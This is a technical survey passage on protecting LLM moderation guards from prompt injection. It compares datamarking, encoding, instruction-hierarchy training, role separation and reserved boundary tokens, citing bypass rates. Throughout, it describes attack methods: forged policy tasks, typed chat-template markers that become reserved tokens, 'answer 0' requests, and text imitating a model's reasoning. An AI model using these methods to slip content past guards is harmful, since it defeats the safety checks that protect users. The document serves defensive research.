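It is reasonable to try datamarking on a guard. Forged structure works because the labels in the content look like the labels in the prompt. If the software marks the whole content, the marks appear in every forged label but not in the genuine ones. Encoding goes further, since the forged labels no longer look like labels. However, Shieldstral accepted forged labels that looked quite unlike the real ones, so it might also accept labels marked with carets.

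The argument against transforming the content is that it changes what the guard has to judge. An assistant summarizing an email needs only the gist, but a guard may need the exact spelling of a slur, the spacing used to disguise it, or the indentation of code. Datamarking in its basic form replaces spaces, tabs and line breaks with the same marker, so poems, tables and repeated adverts lose their layout. An operator could use a second marker for line breaks, or insert marks without removing the spaces. Hines and colleagues themselves say that datamarking may not suit inputs such as code.

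The content may also already use the marker for something else. On a mathematics forum, for example, the caret means "to the power of". Hines and colleagues suggest a character from Unicode's private-use area, which ordinary text doesn't contain and which the software can delete from the content if it appears there.

If the Gemini researchers are right that breaking up tokens makes an injected instruction harder to recognize, it could also make a threat or a drug name harder to recognize. That would barely affect a model summarizing the text, but recognizing such things is the guard's whole job. The guard also has to recognize the injection itself when the policy prohibits injections.

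### The nearest thing to a test

Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings*, come closest to measuring this. They tested spring 2024 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o on nine tasks with encoded input, including about 1,700 items from WildGuard, a moderation dataset of prompts and responses labeled for harmfulness. The table gives the models' scores on four of the tasks, where higher is better.

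| Task | GPT-4, plain | GPT-4, base64 | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation (WildGuard) | 77.5 | 80.5 | 80.8 | 58.2 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94.2 | 95.9 | 91.7 | 72.8 |
| Academic exam questions | 83.0 | 44.6 | 79.9 | 64.9 |
| Mathematics in several languages | 38.6 | 19.1 | 53.1 | 5.2 |

Base64 encoding slightly raised GPT-4's moderation score but lowered GPT-4o's by more than 22 points. The two models came out about a month apart and scored similarly on plain text, so an operator could not have predicted this difference from their general ability. The difference also complicates the 2024 advice to use encoding with the most capable models. GPT-4 handled encoded reviews well but encoded exam questions badly, so results on one classification task don't carry over to another.

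These are general-purpose models, and the moderation items contained no attacks, so the scores measure how well the models read encoded text, not how well they resist manipulation. The table also combines missed violations and false alarms in a single score. Current frontier models may well decode base64 more reliably, but guards are often far smaller, and their developers train them mainly on plain text. A guard that misreads an encoded post still returns a verdict, with no sign of the error.

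Zhang and colleagues' own method runs the model on the plain text, on the base64 version, and on a Caesar cipher version, with each letter shifted three places. For classification, it adds up each label's three probabilities and picks the label with the highest total. This scored 80.3 on moderation with GPT-4 and 82.0 with GPT-4o, at least as good as plain text alone. On the four sets of attacks they took from BIPIA, the success rate against GPT-4o fell from 7.6–36.8% to at most 1.5%.

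A guard that produces a score for each label could use this directly, but one very confident run can outweigh the other two. Suppose a forged task makes the guard give the plain version a 99% chance of being safe, while it gives each encoded version a 70% chance of being a violation. "Safe" gets 0.99 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 1.59 and "violating" gets 1.41, so the post passes. An operator could instead flag a post if any of the three runs flags it, but this would produce more false alarms.

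### What it costs in tokens

Base64 turns every 3 bytes into 4 characters, so English text grows by a third. The number of tokens can grow by more, because tokenizers typically give common words a token each but split base64 into short fragments. The growth in characters differs for other scripts. A Chinese character, for example, usually takes 3 bytes, so it becomes 4 characters of base64.

Zhang and colleagues measured the total cost of a news summarization task, counting each output token as four input tokens. Base64 multiplied the cost by 1.31, the Caesar cipher by 1.03 and the three-run method by 3.46. A method they call datamark multiplied it by 1.11, but they describe it as adding boundary characters, which sounds closer to delimiting. The Gemini researchers estimate that Google's eight-character marking roughly doubles the untrusted part of the prompt, usually adding 100 to 200 tokens.

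None of these ratios transfers to a guard, which outputs far fewer tokens and whose input includes a policy that stays in plain text. Suppose that encoding triples the tokens in the content and that the policy takes 600 tokens. A 30-token post then increases the whole input from 630 tokens to 690, or about 10%. A 3,000-token document increases it from 3,600 to 9,600, or about 2.7 times as many. Operators can measure the increase for their own content by running a sample through the guard's tokenizer with and without the transformation.

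### Content that arrives already encoded

People post base64 for ordinary reasons, such as sharing a configuration file, but also to hide things. Microsoft lists encoding attacks among the user attacks that Prompt Shields checks for. Spotlighting makes encoded content harder to judge.

Basic datamarking leaves a long base64 string unmarked because the string contains no spaces. Inserting markers at random positions would fix this. Encoding the content adds a second layer to the string. If a member posts the 40 characters of base64 from the example above, the software turns them into 56. The guard has to decode once to recover what the member wrote, and then decide whether to decode again. It may pass a violation that the recipient can easily decode if it stops there, but decoding further means judging something that most readers of the forum will never see.

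The policy can settle which of these the operator wants by stating that the software added exactly one layer and that any further layer belongs to the post. Nobody appears to have measured whether a guard can keep count of the layers. Encoding everything also hides a useful clue. A block of base64 stands out in a plain post and may be reason enough to flag the post or send it to a human, but once the software has encoded the whole post, the block looks like everything around it until the guard decodes it. It may be safer for the software to look for encoded passages before it transforms anything, and to pass the result to the guard in a separate field.

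### Claims that contain no instruction

Spotlighting can only help against text that gives the model instructions. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) examines investigators' use of language models to analyze seized devices, where the suspect may have written much of the evidence. It points out that current defenses are designed for attacks that arrive as instructions. A false statement contains no instruction for those defenses to isolate.

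An advert on the gaming forum might claim that the moderators approved it on Monday. Putting a caret between every two words doesn't change the claim, so the guard could correctly attribute it to the advertiser and still treat it as true.

The evidence on how often forged approvals work is mixed. They got some phishing emails past the commercial judge JEV, but Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Thornton in which comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. The results may differ because a reviewer can check the code itself. Operators can at least state in the policy that approvals count only if they come from a field that outsiders can't write to.

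### An experiment that would settle it

No one appears to have published a test of datamarking or encoding on a purpose-built guard under attack. Such a test would take little effort, because several guards are open-weight and Kanwat's attacks and code are public.

A test of marking and encoding would need at least two guards, one small and one large, and the same violating and harmless posts in every condition. Some posts should contain code, several lines, Chinese text or base64. The test would compare plain text, a nonce fence, datamarking and base64, each explained in the prompt. Another condition would add the marks without explaining them. The attacks would include embedded instructions, forged tasks and false approvals, and at least one attacker should know the method and adapt to it. With about 160 flagged posts per condition, the test could reliably detect a fall in the bypass rate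 from 93%, the figure for a nonce fence on Shieldstral, to 83%.

Bypass rate alone would be misleading here, because a guard that can't read base64 may flag very little even without an attack, or may flag everything that looks strange. Researchers would have to set the threshold separately for each condition to keep the false-positive rate the same, and report the share of all violating posts that get through, with and without an attack.

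Comparing unexplained marks with explained ones would show why the method works, if it does. If the unexplained marks stop as many forgeries, the benefit comes from breaking up the text, and operators should expect to lose some recall on ordinary violations too. If the explained marks stop clearly more forgeries and recall doesn't fall, the guard is using the marks to tell content from policy, as Hines and colleagues intended.

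## Putting the policy in a higher-priority message role

The operator puts the policy in a high-priority message role and the content in a low-priority one. The prompt has to explain delimiters and markers, but not message roles, because the model's developer has already trained the model to give some roles more weight than others.

Putting the policy in a higher-priority role takes almost no work with gpt-oss-safeguard because, as OpenAI notes, serving software such as vLLM applies the harmony format automatically. The role is only a word in a header, so any priority it gives the policy comes from training.

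### How a model learns to rank roles

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models often gave a developer's system message no more weight than text from a stranger. They proposed training models to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. A lower-priority instruction is "aligned" if it fits the higher-priority ones, so a car sales bot should agree when a user asks it to speak Spanish. An instruction is "misaligned" if it conflicts with the higher-priority ones or is unrelated to them. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

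Aligned and misaligned instructions need different training examples. For aligned instructions, Wallace and colleagues split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and spread them across the roles. The correct answer was still the whole poem. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never received them.

A guard's job most resembles what Wallace and colleagues call a closed-domain task, such as translating or summarizing a text. They argue that the text in such a task can't contain any legitimate instructions. In one training example, the system message asks for the main verbs in some sentences, and the user message tells the model to become a greeting bot and output only a greeting. The correct answer is "are, output", the verbs of the injected text.

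To get correct answers like this one, they gave a model an extra system message telling it to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded the cases where the injection succeeded anyway, then trained on the rest without the extra message. They also advised developers to put the task in the system message and third-party text in the user message. OpenAI later recommended the same layout for its guard.

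Wallace and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model's defense against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%, and its robustness to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. Describing the hierarchy in the system message without the training worked far less well. However, the trained model refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks, and the researchers expected that powerful adversarial attacks would still succeed.

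### Hierarchy training since 2024

OpenAI has since added a developer role between system and user. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on five levels, while earlier published recipes used at most three or four. A guard mainly needs to distinguish the policy from the text it is judging, so extra levels are of little use to it.

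How reliably a model keeps to the ranking under attack is more relevant. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set that OpenAI built to improve this reliability. Each task has a high-priority instruction, such as never to output a certain word, and a short Python program can check whether the model followed it. An attacker model writes the low-priority message, tries it on the current version of the model in training, and revises it. In one group of tasks, which is close to classification, the model has to find the latest city name in a message and output a single line naming one of seven permitted cities.

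Training GPT-5-Mini this way raised its average robustness on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. Paid attackers who could keep refining their attempts succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. Adding a second copy of the model to check the answers for violations lowered the success rate to 7.1%. The trained model was still vulnerable to a persistent automated attacker. When Guo and colleagues froze it and trained another model to attack it, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing.

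A model can appear more robust than it is by refusing anything that looks like an attack. To discourage this, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones in the training set. When they left these out, robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for handling harmless requests correctly fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. A guard could similarly appear robust by flagging every post that contains an instruction.

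Hierarchy training can also make text-level safeguards less useful. Repeating the high-priority instruction after the untrusted text made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust and only slightly less capable. On the hierarchy-trained version, the added safeguards improved robustness less and reduced capability more, and some reduced both. Operators should therefore test a fence or a reminder on their own guard model, even if it helped on an older assistant.

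### How OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two guards that OpenAI made by training the gpt-oss models further. OpenAI used examples of conflicts between roles to train the guards to follow system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. This lets the company that runs the model and the developer who builds on it each set rules at their own level. The content goes in the user message, which has lower priority than both.

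The guards classified content more accurately than the models they came from. They were compared on an internal test that counts an item as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every policy in the prompt. The 120B model's score rose from 32.5% to 46.3%, and the 20B model's rose from 32.1% to 43.6%.

Their hierarchy scores, where higher is better, mostly fell. In the hijacking test, the system message forbids the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition is met, and the user message is written to make the model say it anyway. In the phrase protection test, the system message bans a phrase outright. The other tests check whether the model keeps a password or its system message secret.

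| Test | gpt-oss 120B | Safeguard 120B | gpt-oss 20B | Safeguard 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.639 | 0.512 |
| Phrase protection, rule in system message | 0.912 | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.642 |
| Phrase protection, rule in developer message | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.439 |
| Password protection, rule in system message | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.930 |
| Password protection, rule in developer message | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.946 | 0.921 |
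| System message extraction | 0.832 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.867 |

(OpenAI's table for the phrase and password tests labels two columns "120b". The last one is almost certainly the 20B guard, as in its other tables.)

The guards still keep secrets well, and the larger one became much better at protecting its system message. The big losses are in the tests where an attacker tries to make the guard output a particular phrase. These losses are more worrying because an attacker wants a guard to output one particular answer, "0", and usually doesn't need its secrets. The lowest score, 0.439, is for a rule in the developer message, where the CourtGuard study put its policy.

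OpenAI did not explain the drop and wrote that more research is needed. Perhaps training on policy labeling weakened some of what the models had learned about conflicts in chat, but OpenAI published no experiment that tests this.

The scores also come from chat settings, and OpenAI advises against using these models for chat. The models had no moderation policy to apply and no post to classify, so a hijacking score of 0.512 doesn't mean a bypass rate of 49%. A guard might resist hijacking better when doing the job it was trained for, or it might do worse because an attacker can request "0", an answer the policy already permits.

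### The authority that a user message keeps

That last possibility points to a mismatch between hierarchies and guards. Guo and colleagues state their rule formally. Start with the set *B*₀ of all possible responses and go through the roles from the highest priority to the lowest. The instructions in role *i* define a set *C*ᵢ of acceptable responses, and

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets have a response in common, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

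In words, the model obeys a lower-priority instruction whenever it is compatible with everything above it.

Under the gaming forum's spam policy, the model answers 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, but a post might end with a request to answer 0. If the post is a blatant advert, the policy allows only 1. The request conflicts with the policy, so the model should ignore it. If a member recommends a friend's game server and the policy doesn't settle whether that is spam, both 0 and 1 are acceptable. The request is then compatible with the policy, and the rule leaves only 0. Read literally, the hierarchy lets the author of the post decide borderline cases.

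Even in the clear case, the guard has to judge the post before it can detect that the request conflicts with the policy, and the request is meant to influence that judgment.

The rule makes sense for an assistant, because a user who asks for an answer in Spanish should normally get one. A guard has no similar reason to follow instructions in the content it reviews. Wallace and colleagues' treatment of closed-domain tasks suits a guard better, as does their decision to treat every instruction found while browsing or using tools as misaligned. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, likewise gives quoted text and tool output no authority by default, so instructions inside them count only as information. OpenAI's account of how it trained gpt-oss-safeguard mentions conflicts between system, developer and user messages, but it doesn't mention a level for content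 that has no authority.

A separate role for content, with no authority to give instructions, would probably suit guards better than the user role. Developers could train the guard never to obey anything in that role, even requests compatible with higher-priority instructions. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that roles exist to isolate competing objectives so that developers can optimize each one independently. A role for content under review would isolate the task of judging a text from that of following instructions in it.

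An operator can't get this benefit just by relabeling the content. Sending the content to gpt-oss-safeguard as tool output would depart from the recommended format and is untested. Assistants are also supposed to rely on tool output for facts, so the model might believe a post that falsely claims to have been approved.

gpt-oss-safeguard can also classify a whole conversation. The safe way to do this is to put the transcript, including its role names, inside one user message. If the software instead passes on the messages with their original roles, a system message written by a stranger has the same rank as the policy. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues more generally that correct labeling is a security requirement, because models learn to give more influence to anything with a privileged label.

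### Five guards under attack

Kanwat's benchmark, GuardRebind, includes gpt-oss-safeguard-20B with its policy in the system role, so it directly measures this defense on a guard. The harmful items come from six public datasets. Kanwat ran five controls and 52 families of attack, which differ in features such as label style, language, position and the number of forged tasks. Before running the test items, Kanwat also chose one forgery for each guard, which imitates that guard's whole prompt format, including any turn markers, as plain text.

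The table gives the bypass rates. The last column is the most pessimistic, because Kanwat picked the strongest family for each guard after seeing the results.

| Guard | Harmful items flagged with no attack | Strongest instruction-only attack | Forgery fixed in advance | Strongest of 52 families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 300 of 600 | 7.0% | 71.7% | 99.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 374 of 600 | 2.9% | 100% | 100% |
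| ShieldGemma 2B | 168 of 600 | 20.2% | 73.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 536 of 600 | 0.7% | 81.7% | 93.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 113 of 200 | 6.2% | 71.7% | 100% |

On gpt-oss-safeguard, instructions alone cleared at most 6.2% of the flagged items, while the fixed forgery cleared 71.7% (95% interval 65.2% to 78.5%). The forgery contained no instruction to ignore the policy or answer "safe", so a ranking of instructions had little to act on. The attack that cleared 100% told the model to disregard the earlier text, so it could have worked through persuasion, forged structure or both.

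A smaller check on 30 AdvBench requests supports the view that the guard was often grading the decoy. The guard cleared 93% of the requests when they came with forged structure, a harmless decoy and no command, but none when the decoy was harmful. The check is less reassuring about persuasion, because the guard cleared 6 of the 30 requests (20%) when told to answer "0", although it cleared none when told the content was safe.

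The role boundary may still have made the attack harder. Almost any label style worked for forged tasks on Shieldstral, but generic styles cleared only 2% to 13% on gpt-oss-safeguard. There, the attacker had to imitate new developer and user turns. That is fairly easy because OpenAI has published the format, but it would stop someone who reuses a forgery written for another guard.

We can't say how much of this difference comes from roles, because the two guards also differ in size, training and test items. Their identical 71.7% for the fixed forgery is a coincidence. A cleaner test would run gpt-oss-safeguard on the same attacks twice, once with the policy and content in separate roles and once with both in one message.

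The gpt-oss-safeguard results have other limits. Kanwat used 200 harmful and 200 harmless items, a third as many as for the other guards, because the model ran behind a paid interface. The guard returned only a verdict, so Kanwat couldn't measure how close each decision was or try a stricter threshold. All the benchmark calls went through OpenRouter to a single provider, Groq. Kanwat reports tokenizer checks for the four guards that ran locally, but none for Groq. It is therefore unclear from the results whether the imitated turn markers stayed ordinary text or became real reserved tokens, which depends on the tokenizer rather than the hierarchy.

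When the content contained several forged tasks, gpt-oss-safeguard sometimes returned several verdicts. Kanwat counted an item as flagged if any of its verdicts was 1. Under that rule, two of the attack families got about 3% of items past the guard, but an operator's software would have let through 87% to 91% if it read only the last verdict. An operator can avoid this by rejecting any answer that isn't exactly one verdict.

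### Shortcuts that pass for role recognition

The usual tests don't distinguish a model's ability to resist commands from its ability to recognize roles. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Role Separation* that attacks appear only in the low-priority role, in both training and testing. A model that has learned what attacks look like will therefore score as well as one that has learned to recognize roles.

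To distinguish the two, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data based on Wallace and colleagues' method. Each system message told the model to refuse certain requests. They added a line telling the model to ignore those constraints to either the user message, where it is an attack, or the system message, where it is a legitimate change to the rules. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 100% of the time in the first case and 74% in the second. After fine-tuning, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2%, so the training had made the model less sensitive to roles.

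The same test would work for a guard, with a sentence that permits adverts placed once in the post and once in the policy. A guard that ignores the sentence in both places has learned to disregard that kind of sentence wherever it appears, so it won't follow the policy of an operator who wants to permit adverts.

Wang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on harmless examples, in which the user message could be read either as data or as an instruction. One shortcut the model learned was to rely on the type of task. It obeyed a user's request for a grammar check, apparently because similar tasks had appeared in system messages during training. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its outputs stayed largely the same.

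Another shortcut was to give priority to whatever came nearest the start of the text. In one test, the model resisted every attack when the real task came first, but fewer than half when a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", came before it. Adding empty tokens, or changing only the numbers that encode each token's position, also made the model give the real task less priority.

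Many policies start with such a sentence, so an operator might do better to put the decision rule first. The evidence for this is indirect, because Wang and colleagues tested small general-purpose models they had trained themselves. Position also can't fully explain the attacks on guards, because a forged task still works when it comes after the violating text, further from the start than the real policy.

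Stronger signals of role can reduce these shortcuts. After ordinary fine-tuning, the Llama model resisted 33% of attacks in one set that tried to extract the system message. Training the delimiter tokens as well raised this rate only to 35%. Leaving a large numerical gap between the positions of the system and user tokens raised it to 62%, and adding training examples with the roles' contents swapped raised it to 96%. All of these methods require retraining, which a guard's developer can do but most operators can't.

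### Text that sounds like another role

Ye and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the role from a model's internal activations. For training data, they wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers for each role. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

They then applied the probe to real user messages placed inside tool markers. The probe gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool. It should have identified the text as tool output if the markers determined the model's internal representation. The four models tested included gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, from which OpenAI made its guard models.

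The probe's ratings also predicted whether attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the injected command succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated it least like user text, and 70% of the time when the probe rated it most like user text. A plain-text claim about who wrote the command was enough to change the rating.

These results suggest that models often fail to tell the sides apart, which they must do before they can act on the difference. A guard might mistake a forged policy for a real one because it reads like a policy, whatever role it arrives in. This would fit the 71.7% bypass rate on gpt-oss-safeguard, but Ye and colleagues studied assistants and agents, and didn't probe a guard or test forged policies.

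They did test an attack that could matter especially for reasoning guards. They followed each harmful request with text that imitated the model's own reasoning and argued that the request was permissible. The gpt-oss models complied more than 80% of the time, compared with at most 4% for the plain requests and standard jailbreaks. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, but rewriting the same arguments in a different style cut the success rate across all the models from 61% to 10%. A post could imitate a guard's analysis in the same way, and none of the attack families in GuardRebind covers this.

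Guo and colleagues' trained model became more robust to kinds of attack it hadn't trained on. It also became better at granting harmless requests that looked forbidden, which requires attention to what the system message permits. These results make it hard to fully accept Ye and colleagues' conclusion that current defenses work by memorizing attack patterns. But Guo and colleagues never moved the same instruction from one role to another, so their results can't show that the model recognizes roles.

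The probes also showed that the further a token was from the start of the prompt, the less its internal representation resembled system text. Inserting more system markers did not restore the resemblance. If guards behave the same way, the system role protects the last rules in a long policy less than the first ones, even when nobody is attacking. An operator could check this by moving one rule from the top of the policy to the bottom and measuring how the bypass rate changes for posts that break it.

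## Boundary tokens that content cannot write

A message role protects the policy only if outsiders can't write the markers that assign roles. On open-weight models, an outsider can often produce a marker's reserved token ID by typing the marker's text.

### How typed text becomes a reserved token

A typical tokenizer first searches the text for strings in a table of added tokens, such as the markers for turns, roles and tool results, and replaces each one with its reserved number. A subword model then breaks the rest into ordinary tokens.

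Chat templates depend on the first stage because their markers are text. The serving software usually inserts the content into the template and runs one tokenizer over the whole prompt, so the tokenizer also converts any markers in the content.

Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, state the condition that would rule this out. Let C be the set of reserved numbers that the template uses, t any text an outsider might submit, and E(t) the token numbers that the tokenizer produces from it. Content can't forge a boundary if

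E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every t.

In words, nothing an outsider writes ever turns into a number that the template uses for structure.

In the tokenizer of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, the marker that opens a turn is twelve characters long. Zhan, Song and colleagues point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) that these characters can reach the model either as the marker's single reserved number (c in the table) or as the numbers of six ordinary fragments (s₁ to s₆).

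| How the tokenizer treats the typed marker | E(t) | E(t) ∩ C |
|---|---|---|
| As a reserved token | c | {c} |
| As ordinary text | s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄, s₅, s₆ | ∅ |

Both versions decode to the same twelve characters, so they look identical in a text log. Whoever runs the tokenizer decides which row applies, even when an attacker chooses the characters.

### Two audits of deployed tokenizers

Yang and colleagues started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. They discarded 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers wouldn't load without running the repository's own code. For the remaining 256, they rendered test conversations to find which reserved tokens each template uses. They then typed the text of those tokens into a user message by itself, inside a sentence, repeated, and in several Unicode forms. All 256 tokenizers turned some typed text into a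 reserved token.

The usual remedy is a setting called `split_special_tokens`, which makes the tokenizer treat special tokens as ordinary text. With it on, 56.6% of the tokenizers in the sample were still forgeable. The setting covers only tokens registered as special, and developers often register the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning as ordinary additions to the vocabulary. It worked on every Meta, Google and OpenAI tokenizer in the sample, but 84.7% of the Qwen tokenizers remained forgeable. Operators of Qwen3Guard should therefore test its tokenizer rather than assume the setting is enough.

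Zhan and colleagues used a different counting method and found similar results. They grouped the 400 most downloaded chat models into 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these configurations, which cover 255 of the models, the setting missed the markers for tool output. The two samples probably share many models, so the similar results mainly confirm the method.

A guard that screens forum posts may have no tool turns for an attacker to forge. The missed markers matter more for a guard that checks an agent's tool output or reasons before it answers.

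### Nameless tokenization

Yang and colleagues propose keeping each reserved token's number and learned vector but removing the string that maps to it. Their software makes a separate copy of the tokenizer for content, then empties the copy's table of added tokens and drops the step that inserts sentence markers, leaving only the subword model.

The software then renders the chat template with a placeholder where each message will go. Any marker in the result must come from the template, because the messages haven't been inserted yet. The software converts these markers directly to their reserved numbers and sends everything else, including the messages, through the content encoder.

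This meets the condition by construction. Only the table could produce a number in C, and the table is empty, so the content encoder can't produce one from any string. Yang and colleagues tested this with 16,415 variations on the markers, with changes to case, spacing and Unicode form. Standard tokenization produced a reserved token from 27.3% of them, the usual setting from 5.1%, and nameless tokenization from none.

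The guarantee covers only the conversion of text to token numbers. It doesn't help if an API accepts token numbers directly from outsiders, and it doesn't stop persuasion in plain language. It also requires control of the tokenizer, so an operator who rents a guard through a text-only API depends on the host to keep content from being converted into boundary tokens.

The alternatives change the content. Stripping deletes the markers, masking replaces them with a placeholder, and escaping swaps their characters for lookalikes. These changes barely affect accuracy on ordinary tasks with no attack. Average accuracy across five models was between 88.6% and 89.1% for every method, and nameless tokenization produced exactly the same tokens as standard tokenization.

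The drawback appears when the content contains markers. Yang and colleagues built 200 items that show a model a block of text containing the model's own markers. The model has to copy the block, name the first marker, count the markers, or replace them with the word "redacted". The table gives the average accuracy for two of these tasks and for all four together.

| Treatment of the content | Name the first marker | Count the markers | All four tasks |
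|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tokenization | 20.0% | 6.4% | 8.5% |
| Stripping | 8.8% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Masking | 9.2% | 32.8% | 23.0% |
| Escaping | 9.2% | 39.6% | 24.1% |
| Nameless tokenization | 81.2% | 42.8% | 59.9% |

Standard tokenization scores badly partly because a model that copies a marker may output the token that ends its own turn. A guard doesn't copy its input, so naming and counting are more relevant to it. The blocks are synthetic, and the test doesn't measure how often real content contains markers.

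Unaltered content matters more for a guard than for an assistant, because an imitated marker can be evidence of an attack. The guard may also be screening text for an assistant that receives the original. Suppose the guard's software strips the markers while the assistant's tokenizer converts them to reserved tokens. The guard then approves a post that looks harmless without the markers, and the assistant receives a forged system message.

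### What the reserved token adds to a forgery

To measure how much authority the reserved token carries, Zhan and colleagues kept the text of an attack fixed and changed only its encoding. They used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a tool's output contains an instruction for the agent to call a tool the attacker has chosen. The forged text closed the tool turn, opened a system turn containing the attacker's instruction, and reopened a user turn.

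Encoding the markers as ordinary text also adds 7 to 33 tokens, which could itself affect the model. A control condition therefore kept the reserved tokens but split ordinary words elsewhere to add the same number of tokens. The table gives attack success rates over 400 cases in which the attacker wanted the agent to do something harmful.

| Model | Reserved tokens, with control for length | Markers as ordinary text | Difference in points |
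|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 58.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 60.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 58.6 |

(The differences come from unrounded rates.)

In a second set of 400 cases, where the attacker wanted to steal data, the differences were 39.3 to 65.5 points on the last three models and close to zero on Qwen3-8B. Reasoning apparently allowed Qwen3-8B to recognize the forged turn from its text. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed that reasoning, the difference in the harmful-action cases grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points.

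A marker's authority comes from the single vector the model looks up for its reserved number. On Llama-3.1, replacing this vector with the average of the fragments' vectors cut the success rate from 98.2% to 58.4%, while replacing it with another reserved token's vector left the rate at 96.1%. Zhan and colleagues suggest that because the markers appear only at real boundaries during post-training, their vectors can come to signal that a new turn with new instructions has begun.

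Yang and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They put an injected command in a user message, while the system message described a simple task such as classifying sentiment. Averaged over five models, the command succeeded 62.4% of the time without markers. Adding forged turn markers as ordinary text raised this to 92.8%, and encoding them as reserved tokens raised it to 99.9%. The markers' appearance therefore accounted for 30.4 points of the increase, and their identifiers for only 7.1.

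Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, and their results on it show that the two findings are compatible. Yang and colleagues found that the forgery succeeded on this model 99.7% of the time as ordinary text, so reserved tokens could add only 0.3 points. When they added a warning to the system message that the user message was data and not a source of instructions, the forgery succeeded 50.0% of the time as ordinary text and 98.3% with reserved tokens. This 48.3-point difference is close to the 58.2 points that Zhan and colleagues measured with the attack in a tool's output.

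The reserved token seems to matter most when something marks the surrounding text as untrusted, such as a warning or its position in a tool result. Otherwise, text that looks like a new turn is usually enough. This pattern doesn't hold for every model, since the same warning stopped nearly everything on Gemma-4-31B and nothing on gpt-oss-20b.

Removing the identifier can also make a forgery more likely to succeed. When the forgery imitated a system message under the bare task instruction, nameless tokenization raised its average success rate from 46.9% to 68.0%. The forged markers had closed the user's turn when they were encoded as reserved tokens, but as ordinary text they stayed inside that turn along with the command, and models were more likely to comply.

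An attacker who can't write reserved tokens can look for substitutes. Zhan and colleagues tried 115 to 133 alternative spellings of the markers on each model. The best spelling for each model brought the attack's success rate to within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the rate without the defense. On three of the four models, that spelling used ordinary tokens whose vectors were close to those of the reserved tokens.

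None of these experiments used a guard. The closest evidence comes from gpt-oss-20b, from which OpenAI made its smaller guard. It obeyed Yang and colleagues' main test command at least 98% of the time under both standard and nameless tokenization, so closing the identifier channel did not protect it on this test. Forged tasks may not need turn markers, and untrained boundary tokens did not protect Shieldstral from such tasks.

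### Boundary tokens with trained meanings

Developers can train new tokens to mean "this is a boundary" while keeping the model's weights frozen. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, trained five new token vectors that go in front of the entire input. A developer can leave these tokens out to get the original model back. Training them for a model with seven or eight billion parameters took an hour on four A100 processors.

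*LTBD* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) places the trained vectors at the boundaries instead. Its Learnable Trust-Boundary Delimiters are four tokens that mark the start and end of the instructions and of the data. In a model with 4,096-dimensional vectors, this means training 16,384 numbers.

For each training example, they first ran the frozen model on an instruction and some harmless data to get the answer y⁺. In half of the examples they left the data alone, and in the other half they added an attack wherever there was data to add it to. They then recorded the undefended model's answer to the attacked input, y⁻. With x as the input containing the four tokens, the loss on an attacked example is

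L = −log p(y⁺ | x) − λ log σ( β [ log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x) ] )

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, λ is 0.3 and β is 0.1. The first term gets smaller as the original answer becomes more likely. The second gets smaller as the original answer becomes more likely relative to the answer under attack. On examples without an attack, only the first term applies.

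On AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions with a simple injected command, the four undefended models obeyed the command 55% to 94% of the time. With the boundary tokens, none ever did. Attacks still succeeded 1.6% to 2.0% of the time on the SEP items that Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues built to measure separation, and 1.8% to 12.7% of the time on the small CyberSecEval2 benchmark. The quality of ordinary answers mostly stayed the same or rose slightly.

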